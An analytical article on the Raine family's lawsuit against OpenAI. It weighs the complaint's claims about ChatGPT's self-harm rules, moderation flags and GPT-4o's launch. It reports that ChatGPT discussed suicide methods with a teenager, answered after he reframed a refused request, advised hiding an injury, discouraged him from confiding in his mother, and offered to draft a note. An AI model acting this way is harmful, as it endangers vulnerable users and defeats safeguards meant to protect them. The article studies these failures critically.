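# The Raine family's amended complaint against OpenAI over ChatGPT's self-harm rules

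## Adam Raine's death and the first lawsuit, September 2024 to September 2025

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, are suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, for wrongful death in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, October 22, 2025) alleges that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's written rules on suicide and self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025, before Adam's death, to keep users engaged. The amendment drew attention because it changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) says in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that this change could raise the damages.

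### From schoolwork to crisis

Much of what outsiders know about Adam's chats comes from excerpts in the family's court papers. The excerpts begin in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He asked about universities and medical careers, and in October about California's rules for teenage drivers. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. His parents allege that ChatGPT answered with sympathy and open-ended questions and did not suggest that he talk to a professional. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when his anxiety was bad.

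The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods from January 2025. Fortune (2025) dates his first questions on the subject to December 2024. Some, but not all, of the replies included crisis resources. In one exchange in March, ChatGPT at first resisted and pointed him to help, then answered after he gave a different reason for asking.

The complaint lists four suicide attempts before his death, on March 22, 24 and 27 and on April 4, and Adam told ChatGPT about each one. After the third, ChatGPT warned him that his life could be in danger, and after the fourth it gave first-aid advice and suggested medical attention. But it also advised him on hiding an injury, and it dropped the subject of medical care when he made light of his wounds. On March 27 he described a hard conversation with his mother, and ChatGPT advised him against opening up to her for now. When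 he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for someone to find so that they would stop him, it urged him not to leave one.

In Adam's last days, ChatGPT offered to help him write a note to his parents. The summary in the family's papers puts the offer five days before his death, but the detailed chronology puts it on April 10. In the early hours of April 11, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT discussed them with him. His mother found him a few hours later.

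Adam Raine's parents had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they were looking for signs of bullying or trouble on social media, Raine (2025) told the Senate in *Written Testimony*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and points to suicidal thoughts that Adam reported having for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

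### How the model, its rules and the moderation system fit together

ChatGPT uses a chat model to compose each reply from the conversation so far. Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI uses it to guide training, not to check each reply, so the model may not follow a given rule in a given chat.

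A separate moderation system, built from classifiers, checks messages and images and scores them for content such as self-harm or violence. Each company decides how its product responds to a high score. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to steer people toward help. If a reply breaks that training and a classifier catches it, the system blocks the reply, with stronger protections for minors. A small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

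A harmful reply can occur because the written rules permit it, because training failed to instill those rules, or because a classifier missed the reply. The family's October amendment targets the written rules, while its August complaint relied much more heavily on the moderation system and on numbers.

### What the moderation counts show

In their *Complaint* of August 26, Raine and Raine (2025) put Adam's mentions of suicide at 213 and ChatGPT's at 1,275, six times as many. They also wrote that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

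The first two figures are counts of mentions. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), Adam's father treated the six-to-one ratio as proof that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep his son talking. The ratio alone does not prove this, because a reply that names a suicide hotline adds to ChatGPT's total just as a harmful reply does, and chatbots tend to write more than their users.

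A flag means that the classifier rated content as likely to fit one of OpenAI's harm categories. Three of these concern self-harm: content that promotes, encourages or depicts it; a speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to; and instructions or encouragement to do it. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the content fits the category, not the danger the writer is in. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or lower.

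OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, also advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. It cautions that a refusal or other safety-minded reply can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. This matters here because the complaint is unclear about who wrote the 377 flagged messages. One passage attributes them all to Adam, while another refers only to "messages". If the total includes ChatGPT's replies, some of the flags may belong to replies that urged him to get help.

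It is also unclear when the scores were produced. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it happened. Yet in his answers to senators, Raine attributed the figure of 1,275 to "our analysis of the chats" and wrote that the family "believe" OpenAI was flagging them internally. OpenAI offers its moderation model to developers for free, so someone with a copy of the chats could have produced such scores after the death. The timing matters a great deal to a claim about what OpenAI knew, but it may matter little to a claim that the product was badly designed, since either way the software could recognize much of what Adam wrote. Even if a flag was raised while he was alive, that would not show that an employee saw it.

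The complaint also claims, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content "with up to 99.8% accuracy". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) later reported lower scores for text on a different measure, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the classifier catches). On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. These results do not contradict the 99.8% accuracy figure, because where harmful content is rare, even a classifier that flagged nothing would be right nearly all the time. But they make that figure a poor guide to how many dangerous messages the tool would catch.

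The family's own account supports that reading, since it says that the photograph Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI lists self-harm among the categories that its moderation model can detect in images, so the model appears to have simply missed it. This weakens the allegation that the software detected everything, but it hardly helps OpenAI, because its safeguard failed when it was most needed.

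The October amendment brought more figures. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page news alert that presents the family's case, gives the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language as 1.6% in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. If those shares are right, heavier use alone does not explain the rise. But 17% of 300 is about 50 chats a day, which would exceed the complaint's total of 377 flags in little more than a week. The family must have used a much broader test for "self-harm language" than the moderation flag, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

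### The complaint of August 26, 2025

The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Another family had brought a similar case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, in the fall of 2024. The judge in that case had let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

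Raine and Raine sued three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent, the for-profit subsidiary that runs ChatGPT, and the company that holds the intellectual property. They also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive, along with up to ten employees and ten investors whose names they did not yet know. They made seven claims:

1. strict product liability for a design defect;
2. strict product liability for failure to warn;
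3. negligent design;
4. negligent failure to warn;
5. violation of California's Unfair Competition Law;
6. wrongful death; and
7. a survival action.

Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not require proof that the maker was careless. Under the California test the family invokes, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The fifth claim, which names only the companies, rests partly on a state law against aiding or encouraging suicide and partly on the licensing rules for psychologists. The wrongful death claim covers the parents' own losses, while the survival action covers what Adam could have claimed had he lived, including for his suffering before he died.

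Much of the complaint concerns the launch of GPT-4o. The family alleges that Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and moved OpenAI's launch up to May 13. According to press reports the family cites, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to meet that date. Altman reportedly overruled, personally, staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks, left within days.

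These reports are consistent with a hurried launch, but they do not establish that OpenAI skipped tests on self-harm, since the staff who called the process "squeezed" worked on the preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks. The family has more direct evidence in the document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests that used single questions and 73.5% in tests that used conversations of several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before launch. The scores do not prove this, because they are later results and do not record what the company did in May 2024, but they show that a perfect score on single questions did not guarantee the same performance in long conversations like Adam's. The family alleges that by March 2025 he was spending 3.7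 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The August complaint also alleged that the Model Spec gave contradictory instructions. It blamed this on OpenAI's rush and did not yet accuse the company of removing protections on purpose.

The parents asked for damages, including punitive damages, and for the return of Adam's subscription fees. They also asked the court to order changes to ChatGPT:

- age verification for all users, with parental consent and parental controls for minors;
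- automatic ending of a conversation when it turns to methods of self-harm or suicide;
- refusals of questions about methods that no user can get around;
- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- clear warnings about psychological dependency, and no marketing to minors without safety disclosures; and
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In the complaint, the Raine family also sought the deletion of models built from the conversations of Adam and other minors without proper safeguards.

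The family argued that ChatGPT could feasibly have ended conversations automatically, citing its refusal to reproduce a whole book because of copyright and its refusal to make Adam an image of a public figure. In both examples ChatGPT turned down a single request, and in the second it went on to offer help with something else. The examples support the demand for firm refusals, but they are not evidence that OpenAI already had, and withheld, a mechanism for closing conversations.

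OpenAI published its post about people in distress on the day the family sued. The post did not name Adam, referring only to "recent heartbreaking cases", but it acknowledged a weakness directly relevant to his. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company also acknowledged that its classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

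The family took the post as an admission that OpenAI had known of the flaw and hidden it. The post only partly supports that reading, because OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" but gave no date, so it is unclear whether the company knew before April 2025.

With his wife Maria seated behind him, Matthew Raine told a Senate panel on September 16 that OpenAI should guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o from the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025).

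## OpenAI's written rules on self-harm, 2022 to April 2025, and the family's reading of them

The Raines base their October allegations on three texts: OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, the first Model Spec of May 8, 2024, and the revision of February 12, 2025. They argue that OpenAI first required ChatGPT to refuse every conversation about suicide, then ordered it to stay in such conversations, and finally told it only to treat the subject with caution. The passages are short, and their placement matters as much as their wording because both versions of the Model Spec give some instructions more authority than others.

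| Document | Words on self-harm | Place in the document | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | List of inappropriate content | No ranking |
| May 2024 Model Spec | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "Don't provide information hazards" | Rule |
| May 2024 Model Spec | "should not change or quit the conversation" | "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" | Default |
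| February 2025 Model Spec | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "Take extra care in risky situations" | Platform level |
| February 2025 Model Spec | "should never change or quit the conversation" | "Take extra care in risky situations" | User level |

### The 2022 guidelines

OpenAI published the guidelines in February 2023 with a post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). According to the post, human reviewers followed the guidelines when rating possible replies to sample questions, and the model then learned from the ratings. The guidelines were therefore instructions to people and affected the model indirectly, although the family writes that ChatGPT "was programmed to issue an outright refusal". Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's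 release.

The amended complaint reproduces the passage on what to do if a user "requests inappropriate content". The reviewer should still take on the task, but the assistant should give "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". The passage then lists seven kinds of content, from hate to malware. One is self-harm, defined to include suicide and eating disorders.

The passage concerns requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The family reads it more broadly, as requiring ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", even when a user was only expressing suicidal thoughts. "Depicts" could cover a short story, but someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not requesting any content. Kopytoff described the refusal in the same narrow way in 2023, as a response to users who ask for inappropriate content. The passage also doesn't require ChatGPT to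 end a conversation. A user who receives a refusal, which the family calls a "hard stop", can send another message.

This does not prove the family wrong about how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI wrote that it was sharing only "a portion" of its guidelines, on political and controversial topics, so an unpublished part may have dealt with people in distress. The company also met its reviewers weekly and promised them clearer instructions. The published text, last updated in December 2022, is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers were doing in spring 2024, although the family treats it as the rule in force until then.

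OpenAI's account conflicts with the family's. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI dated the training in "supportive, empathic language" to early 2023, more than a year before the first Model Spec. The company has an obvious interest in that account. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a paper on OpenAI's safety training, partly fits it. The paper uses a question about suicide as its example of a request that calls for a soft refusal rather than a hard one, and it requires an empathetic apology in the reply. But the paper appeared after the May 2024 Model Spec, so it cannot show how ChatGPT replied before then. The full guidelines for reviewers would be much better evidence.

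### May 2024: a rule and a default

In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) put the prohibition on encouraging or enabling self-harm among the rules, which neither users nor developers can override. The same heading also prohibits giving instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the draft, proposes separate rules for the two subjects. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about ways to die by suicide. The approved reply declines and begins to offer support, while the reply marked as wrong begins to list methods.

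OpenAI's rules therefore still called for refusing this kind of request. The new wording is looser than the 2022 wording because it drops "depicts", but arguably stricter because it adds "enable", which covers practical instructions more clearly than any verb in the 2022 definition.

The instruction to stay in the conversation is a default. On mental health, ChatGPT should give users space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. It should stay in the conversation and on the subject, without claiming to know how the user feels. The next sentence in OpenAI's rules refers readers back to the rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. The family's quotation in the body of the complaint stops just before that sentence.

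The omission matters because the family argues that OpenAI reversed its priorities. "Engagement became the primary directive", they write, and OpenAI prohibited encouraging self-harm "only after" telling ChatGPT to remain in the conversation "no matter what". Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) calls the prohibition a "secondary directive". In OpenAI's document, however, the prohibition comes first and has the higher authority, and "no matter what" is the family's phrase. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes defaults as "consistent with objectives and rules", so a default cannot override a rule.

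The family also calls the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", but OpenAI's examples suggest that a single reply can satisfy both. When a user admits to suicidal thoughts, the approved reply acknowledges the pain, suggests talking to someone trusted and gives crisis lines. It neither helps with self-harm nor changes the subject. The complaint is also inconsistent about refusal. In one passage, the family says OpenAI removed the rule that required it; in another, they say the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". Both can be true only if the family means that OpenAI still required ChatGPT to refuse such requests but no longer required it to refuse to talk at all. The published 2022 passage doesn't contain a requirement to refuse to talk.

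The May 2024 text added, at least in public, an explicit instruction to keep talking. The instruction may have existed inside OpenAI before then, because the company described the Model Spec as bringing together "documentation used at OpenAI today" with its experience and newer research.

The draft's effect on GPT-4o is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", but that parts drew on documents it had already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so the draft is very unlikely to have shaped the launch version, though the older documents may have. OpenAI could have started training on the new text by the time Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024.

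### February 2025: off the disallowed list, but still prohibited

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a longer document with more levels of authority. Under "Do not generate disallowed content" it lists three groups:

- prohibited content, which means only sexual content involving minors;
- restricted content, such as information hazards and sensitive personal data; and
- sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, which is acceptable in some contexts.

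The family is right that OpenAI's February 2025 list of disallowed content does not name self-harm, and that OpenAI had moved it. Self-harm and weapons shared a rule in May 2024, but in February 2025 OpenAI put weapons on the disallowed list and self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations".

The May 2024 prohibition reappears there word for word, under its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm". It has Platform-level authority, so nobody outside OpenAI can override it. OpenAI also added that ChatGPT should convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help, and should always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger. The example response is again a refusal, but with a much fuller message of support.

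The summary at the front of the amended complaint omits the surviving prohibition. Paragraph 15 states that OpenAI removed self-harm from disallowed content and "just instructed" ChatGPT to take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm. The body of the complaint is more accurate. In paragraph 130, the family quotes the prohibition and argues that OpenAI knew it was ineffective, because the company had already told ChatGPT to keep talking. That argument is about how well the prohibition worked, whereas the *News Alert* claims that OpenAI "downgraded the prohibition", which the text of the rules does not support.

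The family argues that the move weakened the prohibition because only the disallowed list requires automatic refusal. But the list and the passages on risky situations both belong to a larger section, "Stay in bounds", and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that section covers all the reasons its models should refuse. The disallowed list's entry on information hazards probably applies to suicide as well. It bars "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that "could harm people or property", with no exception for informational or historical questions. Instructions for suicide seem to fit that wording, although none of OpenAI's examples under the entry concerns suicide.

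In one respect the move made the prohibition stricter. Under the May 2024 draft, ChatGPT was never to refuse tasks such as translating, summarizing or rewriting text that the user had supplied, "notwithstanding the rules stated above", which included the self-harm rule. The February 2025 version of this exception applies only to restricted and sensitive content. A user who supplied a harmful text about self-harm and asked ChatGPT to improve it could have invoked the exception in 2024 but not under the 2025 wording.

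The instructions on mental health changed in the other direction, and the text here better supports the family's reading. The rule that ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation" became "should never". In 2024 ChatGPT was to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources when applicable. In 2025 it was to "gently encourage users to consider" support when appropriate, "and/or" provide those resources, and to help the user feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. A model trained on the 2025 wording might reasonably offer sympathy without a hotline. The stronger duty to point users to help is in the Platform level entry on self-harm, so the model's response may depend heavily on whether it treats a conversation as being about mental health or self-harm.

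All the mental health instructions have User level authority, so users and developers can override them. OpenAI stated more explicitly in 2025 that an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level one. If staying in a conversation would enable self-harm, the prohibition should prevail. But OpenAI gave no example of this and did not say whether ChatGPT should then end the conversation or only decline to help.

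The family derives a three-step script from the new instructions: acknowledge emotion, provide reassurance, continue engagement. They argue that ChatGPT followed it in April, including when it offered to help Adam write to his parents. The replies they quote do fit the script. But the same paragraph of the Model Spec also tells ChatGPT to avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior", so the April replies violated the Model Spec. The family quotes those words but leaves them out of the script. Determining whether an instruction to be warm and keep talking made such violations more likely would require evidence about training and causation, beyond the wording itself.

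The complaint quotes two other passages without their context. The family cites the aim of "maximizing users' autonomy" as a sign of the new priorities, but OpenAI's sentence begins "To the extent it is safe and feasible". The family also treats a warning that the assistant might cause harm by following instructions, for example by "providing self-harm instructions", as an admission that the approach was dangerous. The warning is part of a list of risks, and OpenAI goes on to require refusal or extra caution for certain categories of request.

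OpenAI said it made the revision to support customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom. It wrote that no idea should be off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm to the user or others. The family alleges that the real aim was engagement. Longer use does not appear as a goal in any of the passages on self-harm, but a company would be unlikely to state such a motive in a public document.

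### "Imminent real-world harm"

The *News Alert*'s most serious charge concerns the February 2025 text's instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The lawyers argue that this wording left ChatGPT free to discuss methods in detail as long as death "wasn't happening that very moment".

That instruction is about accidents and physical danger. ChatGPT should warn people, suggest precautions and avoid advice that could get someone hurt. The examples are a gas leak, a stranger lingering outside a house, unstable scaffolding, a pan left on a stove, a first attempt with a chainsaw and a loose grip on a kitchen knife. None involves self-harm, which has a separate entry further down the page. The word "imminent" also appears there, but only in the rule on when ChatGPT must advise immediate help. The prohibition on encouraging or enabling self-harm has no time limit, so it applies to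 a conversation months before a death as much as to one on the same night.

### The instruction to "assume best intentions"

The complaint also blames a more general instruction, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. The family says this contradicted the rule that ChatGPT must refuse requests about suicide, and they attribute the contradiction to OpenAI's hurry in the spring of 2024. They write that on Adam's last night the instruction "overrode every safety protocol".

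The dates do not fit the family's reading. In May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to "assume best intentions" by default, and also by default to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 text, nine months after the launch that supposedly caused it. The ban is in the entry on illicit behavior, where OpenAI did not want the model to question users before deciding whether to refuse. The entries on self-harm and mental health contain no such ban, and ChatGPT was supposed to help users "explore what they are experiencing".

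OpenAI raised "Assume best intentions" to Platform level in February 2025, the same level as the self-harm prohibition, but it still could not override that prohibition. It applies "beyond the specific limitations laid out in Stay in bounds", and the self-harm entry is one of those limitations. If two Platform level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". The benefit of the doubt also extends only to ambiguous requests, and by the family's own account ChatGPT acknowledged on the last night that it knew what Adam was asking. Under the 2025 text, the model should also consider context and "user history if available" when interpreting instructions, although the family alleges that ChatGPT had to ignore what it already knew about Adam and presume innocence each time.

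In a neighboring passage that is more awkward for OpenAI, the company writes that ChatGPT may sometimes provide information "that it would refuse to provide in a different framing", and classes the resulting abuse as human misuse rather than AI misbehavior. Its example is a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods. This resembles the March exchange in which, by the family's account, Adam got an answer by changing his stated reason. For illicit behavior, OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse once a user has shown illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. It wrote no matching sentence for self-harm. The word "enable" arguably requires refusal there too, but the model would have to infer this.

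### The text in April 2025, and months of crisis

Another version of the Model Spec is dated April 11, the day Adam died (OpenAI, 2025). Its passages on self-harm, mental health, disallowed content and best intentions are the same as in the February version. The February wording was therefore OpenAI's published standard throughout the last two months of his life.

ChatGPT's behavior may have differed from OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI wrote in February that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In early tests, its models followed the document much better than its best system of May 2024 had. The company believed most of the improvement came from better training rather than changed policies, and it still saw "significant room for growth". OpenAI therefore cannot use a written prohibition to prove that ChatGPT obeyed it, nor can the family use "never change or quit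 the conversation" to prove that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to do exactly that.

The family's strongest textual evidence is the replies that OpenAI marked as wrong. In both versions, a user says they might kill themselves. One faulted reply declines to talk about it and proposes another subject. Another says that the assistant is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line. According to the complaint, a group of clinicians recommended something quite close to the second reply in September 2025. They said ChatGPT should say at once that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and direct the user to someone they trust or to a crisis line. Whether that would be safer is a clinical question, but the family is right that OpenAI had considered a brief handover to human help and had taught against it.

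Every example on suicide is also a single message with a single reply. None covers someone who comes back night after night, reports an attempt, or makes light of injuries when ChatGPT suggests medical care. OpenAI did write an example that unfolds over time, the one about the stove, in which ChatGPT should stay silent when the cook walks away and speak up when black smoke appears. The self-harm entries contain no comparable example, so it is unclear when a long series of dark conversations amounts to imminent danger. According to the definitions in the 2025 document, when a conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of the history and gives priority to the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI did not specify in the self-harm entries whether ChatGPT must then keep an earlier disclosure of suicidal intent.

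Those entries also do not distinguish between adults and minors. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had historically "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" and that, as ChatGPT grew, it began adding protections for users it knew to be under 18.

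## The claim of intentional misconduct and OpenAI's defence, October 2025 to December 2026

The October 2025 amendment kept the family's seven claims but changed the state of mind they attribute to OpenAI. This matters mainly for punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. The wording of OpenAI's rules is public, but the new charge of intentional misconduct depends on why the company changed them and what it knew at the time.

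### Recklessness, intention and punitive damages

The family's lawyers announced the change in a news alert, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), calling it a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Neither phrase names a claim in the suit. The product liability and negligence claims do not require proof of intent, so the family could win compensation without proving that anyone at OpenAI deliberately put engagement ahead of safety.

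Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. This is a higher standard than for ordinary claims, which need only be more likely true than not. Malice means either intent to injure or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. To show conscious disregard, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew of the danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

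The Raines allege conscious disregard, not that OpenAI wanted Adam or anyone else to die. Ostrovsky likewise says their lawyers must prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. The claim of intentional misconduct is therefore legally close to one of reckless indifference, since reckless indifference to a known danger could already amount to conscious disregard. The family had also asked for punitive damages in August. The amendment mainly supplies better facts, because removing an existing protection suggests that a company knew what the protection was for, whereas a rushed launch suggests that it failed to look for a danger.

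The family seeks punitive damages on the product liability, negligence and survival claims, but not on the wrongful death claim. California generally allows punitive damages only for the wrong done to the person who died, not for the parents' own loss. The complaint does not specify an amount.

### The evidence of motive

Most of the evidence that OpenAI put engagement first is circumstantial. The family points to the race with Google and to OpenAI's valuation, which they say rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. They also cite Altman's description of rival "tribes" inside the company and Leike's complaint, when he left, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid". These statements are better evidence that OpenAI valued speed than that it wanted longer conversations,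 and none of them concerns the rules on self-harm.

The design of GPT-4o is more relevant. OpenAI turned on its memory feature by default, and Adam left it on. The model used warm, first-person language, and the family alleges that it flattered users and often ended replies about suicide with an offer to keep talking. Such an offer is ambiguous evidence of motive, since a helpline volunteer might make it too. The family also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, and not the version he used. The admission does show that the company's training could produce flattery it did not want.

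The most important allegation about what OpenAI knew is that its internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024. If executives saw such data before they approved the February 2025 revision, it would be strong evidence of conscious disregard. But the Raines make this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something without direct knowledge of it. They quote no internal OpenAI document about either change to the rules.

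The news alert's "red flags" from May 2024 to February 2025 also include Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He gave that estimate in a September 2025 interview, after the family sued, so it does not establish what he knew when OpenAI revised the rules.

The family also does not identify who wrote or approved the changes. They allege generally that Altman directed OpenAI's safety policies, and in more detail that he overruled staff who wanted to delay the launch. To win punitive damages, the family would need to link him or another senior manager to the decisions on self-harm, or to other conduct that meets the standard.

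Altman has publicly denied the motive. In a post on October 14, 2025, which the family reproduces, he wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wants that, "not because we are usage-maxxing". Because he is a defendant, his denial proves little. In the same post, he wrote that restrictions adopted for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many other users. OpenAI was evidently weighing caution against ChatGPT's appeal to users by then, but this does not show that it chose engagement over a known risk of death.

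The intentional theory is also in tension with the family's negligence claims. The family calls OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken in long conversations "a distraction" from its decision to remove the refusal rule. Yet their negligence claims rely on that same weakness as a flaw that OpenAI knew about and failed to disclose. The intentional theory holds that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's instructions, while the negligence claims rely on its having stopped following them. Plaintiffs may argue both, and both could be true of different replies, but they require different evidence.

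### Did the February 2025 revision increase Adam's use?

The family's causal argument is based on how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed after February 12, 2025. They write that "after this reprogramming" his engagement "skyrocketed". The first two columns below come from their lawyers' news alert. The last two are calculated by multiplication, taking "a few dozen" to be 36.

| 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Such chats a day | Such chats a week |
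|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% | About 0.6 | About 4 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 | 154 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 | 357 |

"Chats" here almost certainly means messages. The family says that Adam spent 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March, so 200 separate conversations would have lasted about a minute each. They also say that he sent more than 300 messages "in a single day" in his final weeks, and that the daily total, counting ChatGPT's messages as well as his, eventually passed 650. "In a single day" suggests that 300 may be a peak, in which case the April figures in the table are too high for a typical day.

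The "tenfold increase" that the family describes is the growth in the share, from 1.6% to 17%. The number of such messages grew some 85-fold, from roughly one every two days to about 51 a day. Moderation flags grew much less, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The two counts were fairly close in winter, when there were about four such messages a week, but by April there were some 17 times as many messages as flags.

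The two counts differ because they measure different things. The family does not define "self-harm language", but judging by the figures, its count appears to come from a search for words or topics, which would catch far more than the moderation classifier. In a long exchange about suicide, nearly every message may contain a relevant word, while far fewer state an intention or ask for instructions. The larger count is therefore a better guide to how much of Adam's conversation concerned the subject, and the flags to how often OpenAI's software would have reacted.

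Both series rise, but neither shows that the February revision caused the increase. The news alert gives no figure for February, so we can't tell whether the rise began before or after 12 February. The complaint's figures for time spent have a similar gap, going from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March.

The family itself alleges that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, under the May 2024 wording. They could reply that OpenAI first loosened its rules in May 2024, which would fit those exchanges. But Adam began using ChatGPT regularly only in September 2024, so his chats provide no comparison with the period before that change.

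The complaint is also inconsistent about when OpenAI removed the refusal rule. In the factual account, the family says this happened in May 2024. In the strict liability claim, the family writes that ChatGPT refused "for years" and that OpenAI removed the rule in February 2025. If the later date were right, ChatGPT should still have been refusing in January 2025.

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Worsening depression would probably have increased both the time Adam spent on ChatGPT and the share of his messages about self-harm. He had also moved to online schooling because of illness, which may have left him alone with a computer for longer. ChatGPT could also have made matters worse under either version of the rules, if each sympathetic reply drew out another disclosure. Better tests would be to compare data on many users before and after February 12, or to run the same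 conversations through models trained on the old and new wording. OpenAI is the party most likely to have the material for both tests.

Linking one of OpenAI's rules to a particular ChatGPT reply would be difficult. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the usual design-defect analysis may not suit generative AI, because no programmer wrote the specific output. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

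The family could win compensation without the February argument. They allege that defects in GPT-4o were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, and a model that explained suicide methods to a 16-year-old could be defective whichever version of the rules was in force. The argument's weakness matters more to the claim of intentional misconduct, which depends on a deliberate change that had consequences.

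### OpenAI's answer of November 2025

OpenAI did not respond when Ostrovsky asked about the amendment in October. It filed its answer, the formal reply to the complaint, in late November. It called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility, and relied heavily on what he had written to ChatGPT. The family had already responded to most of OpenAI's arguments in the amended complaint, filed a month earlier.

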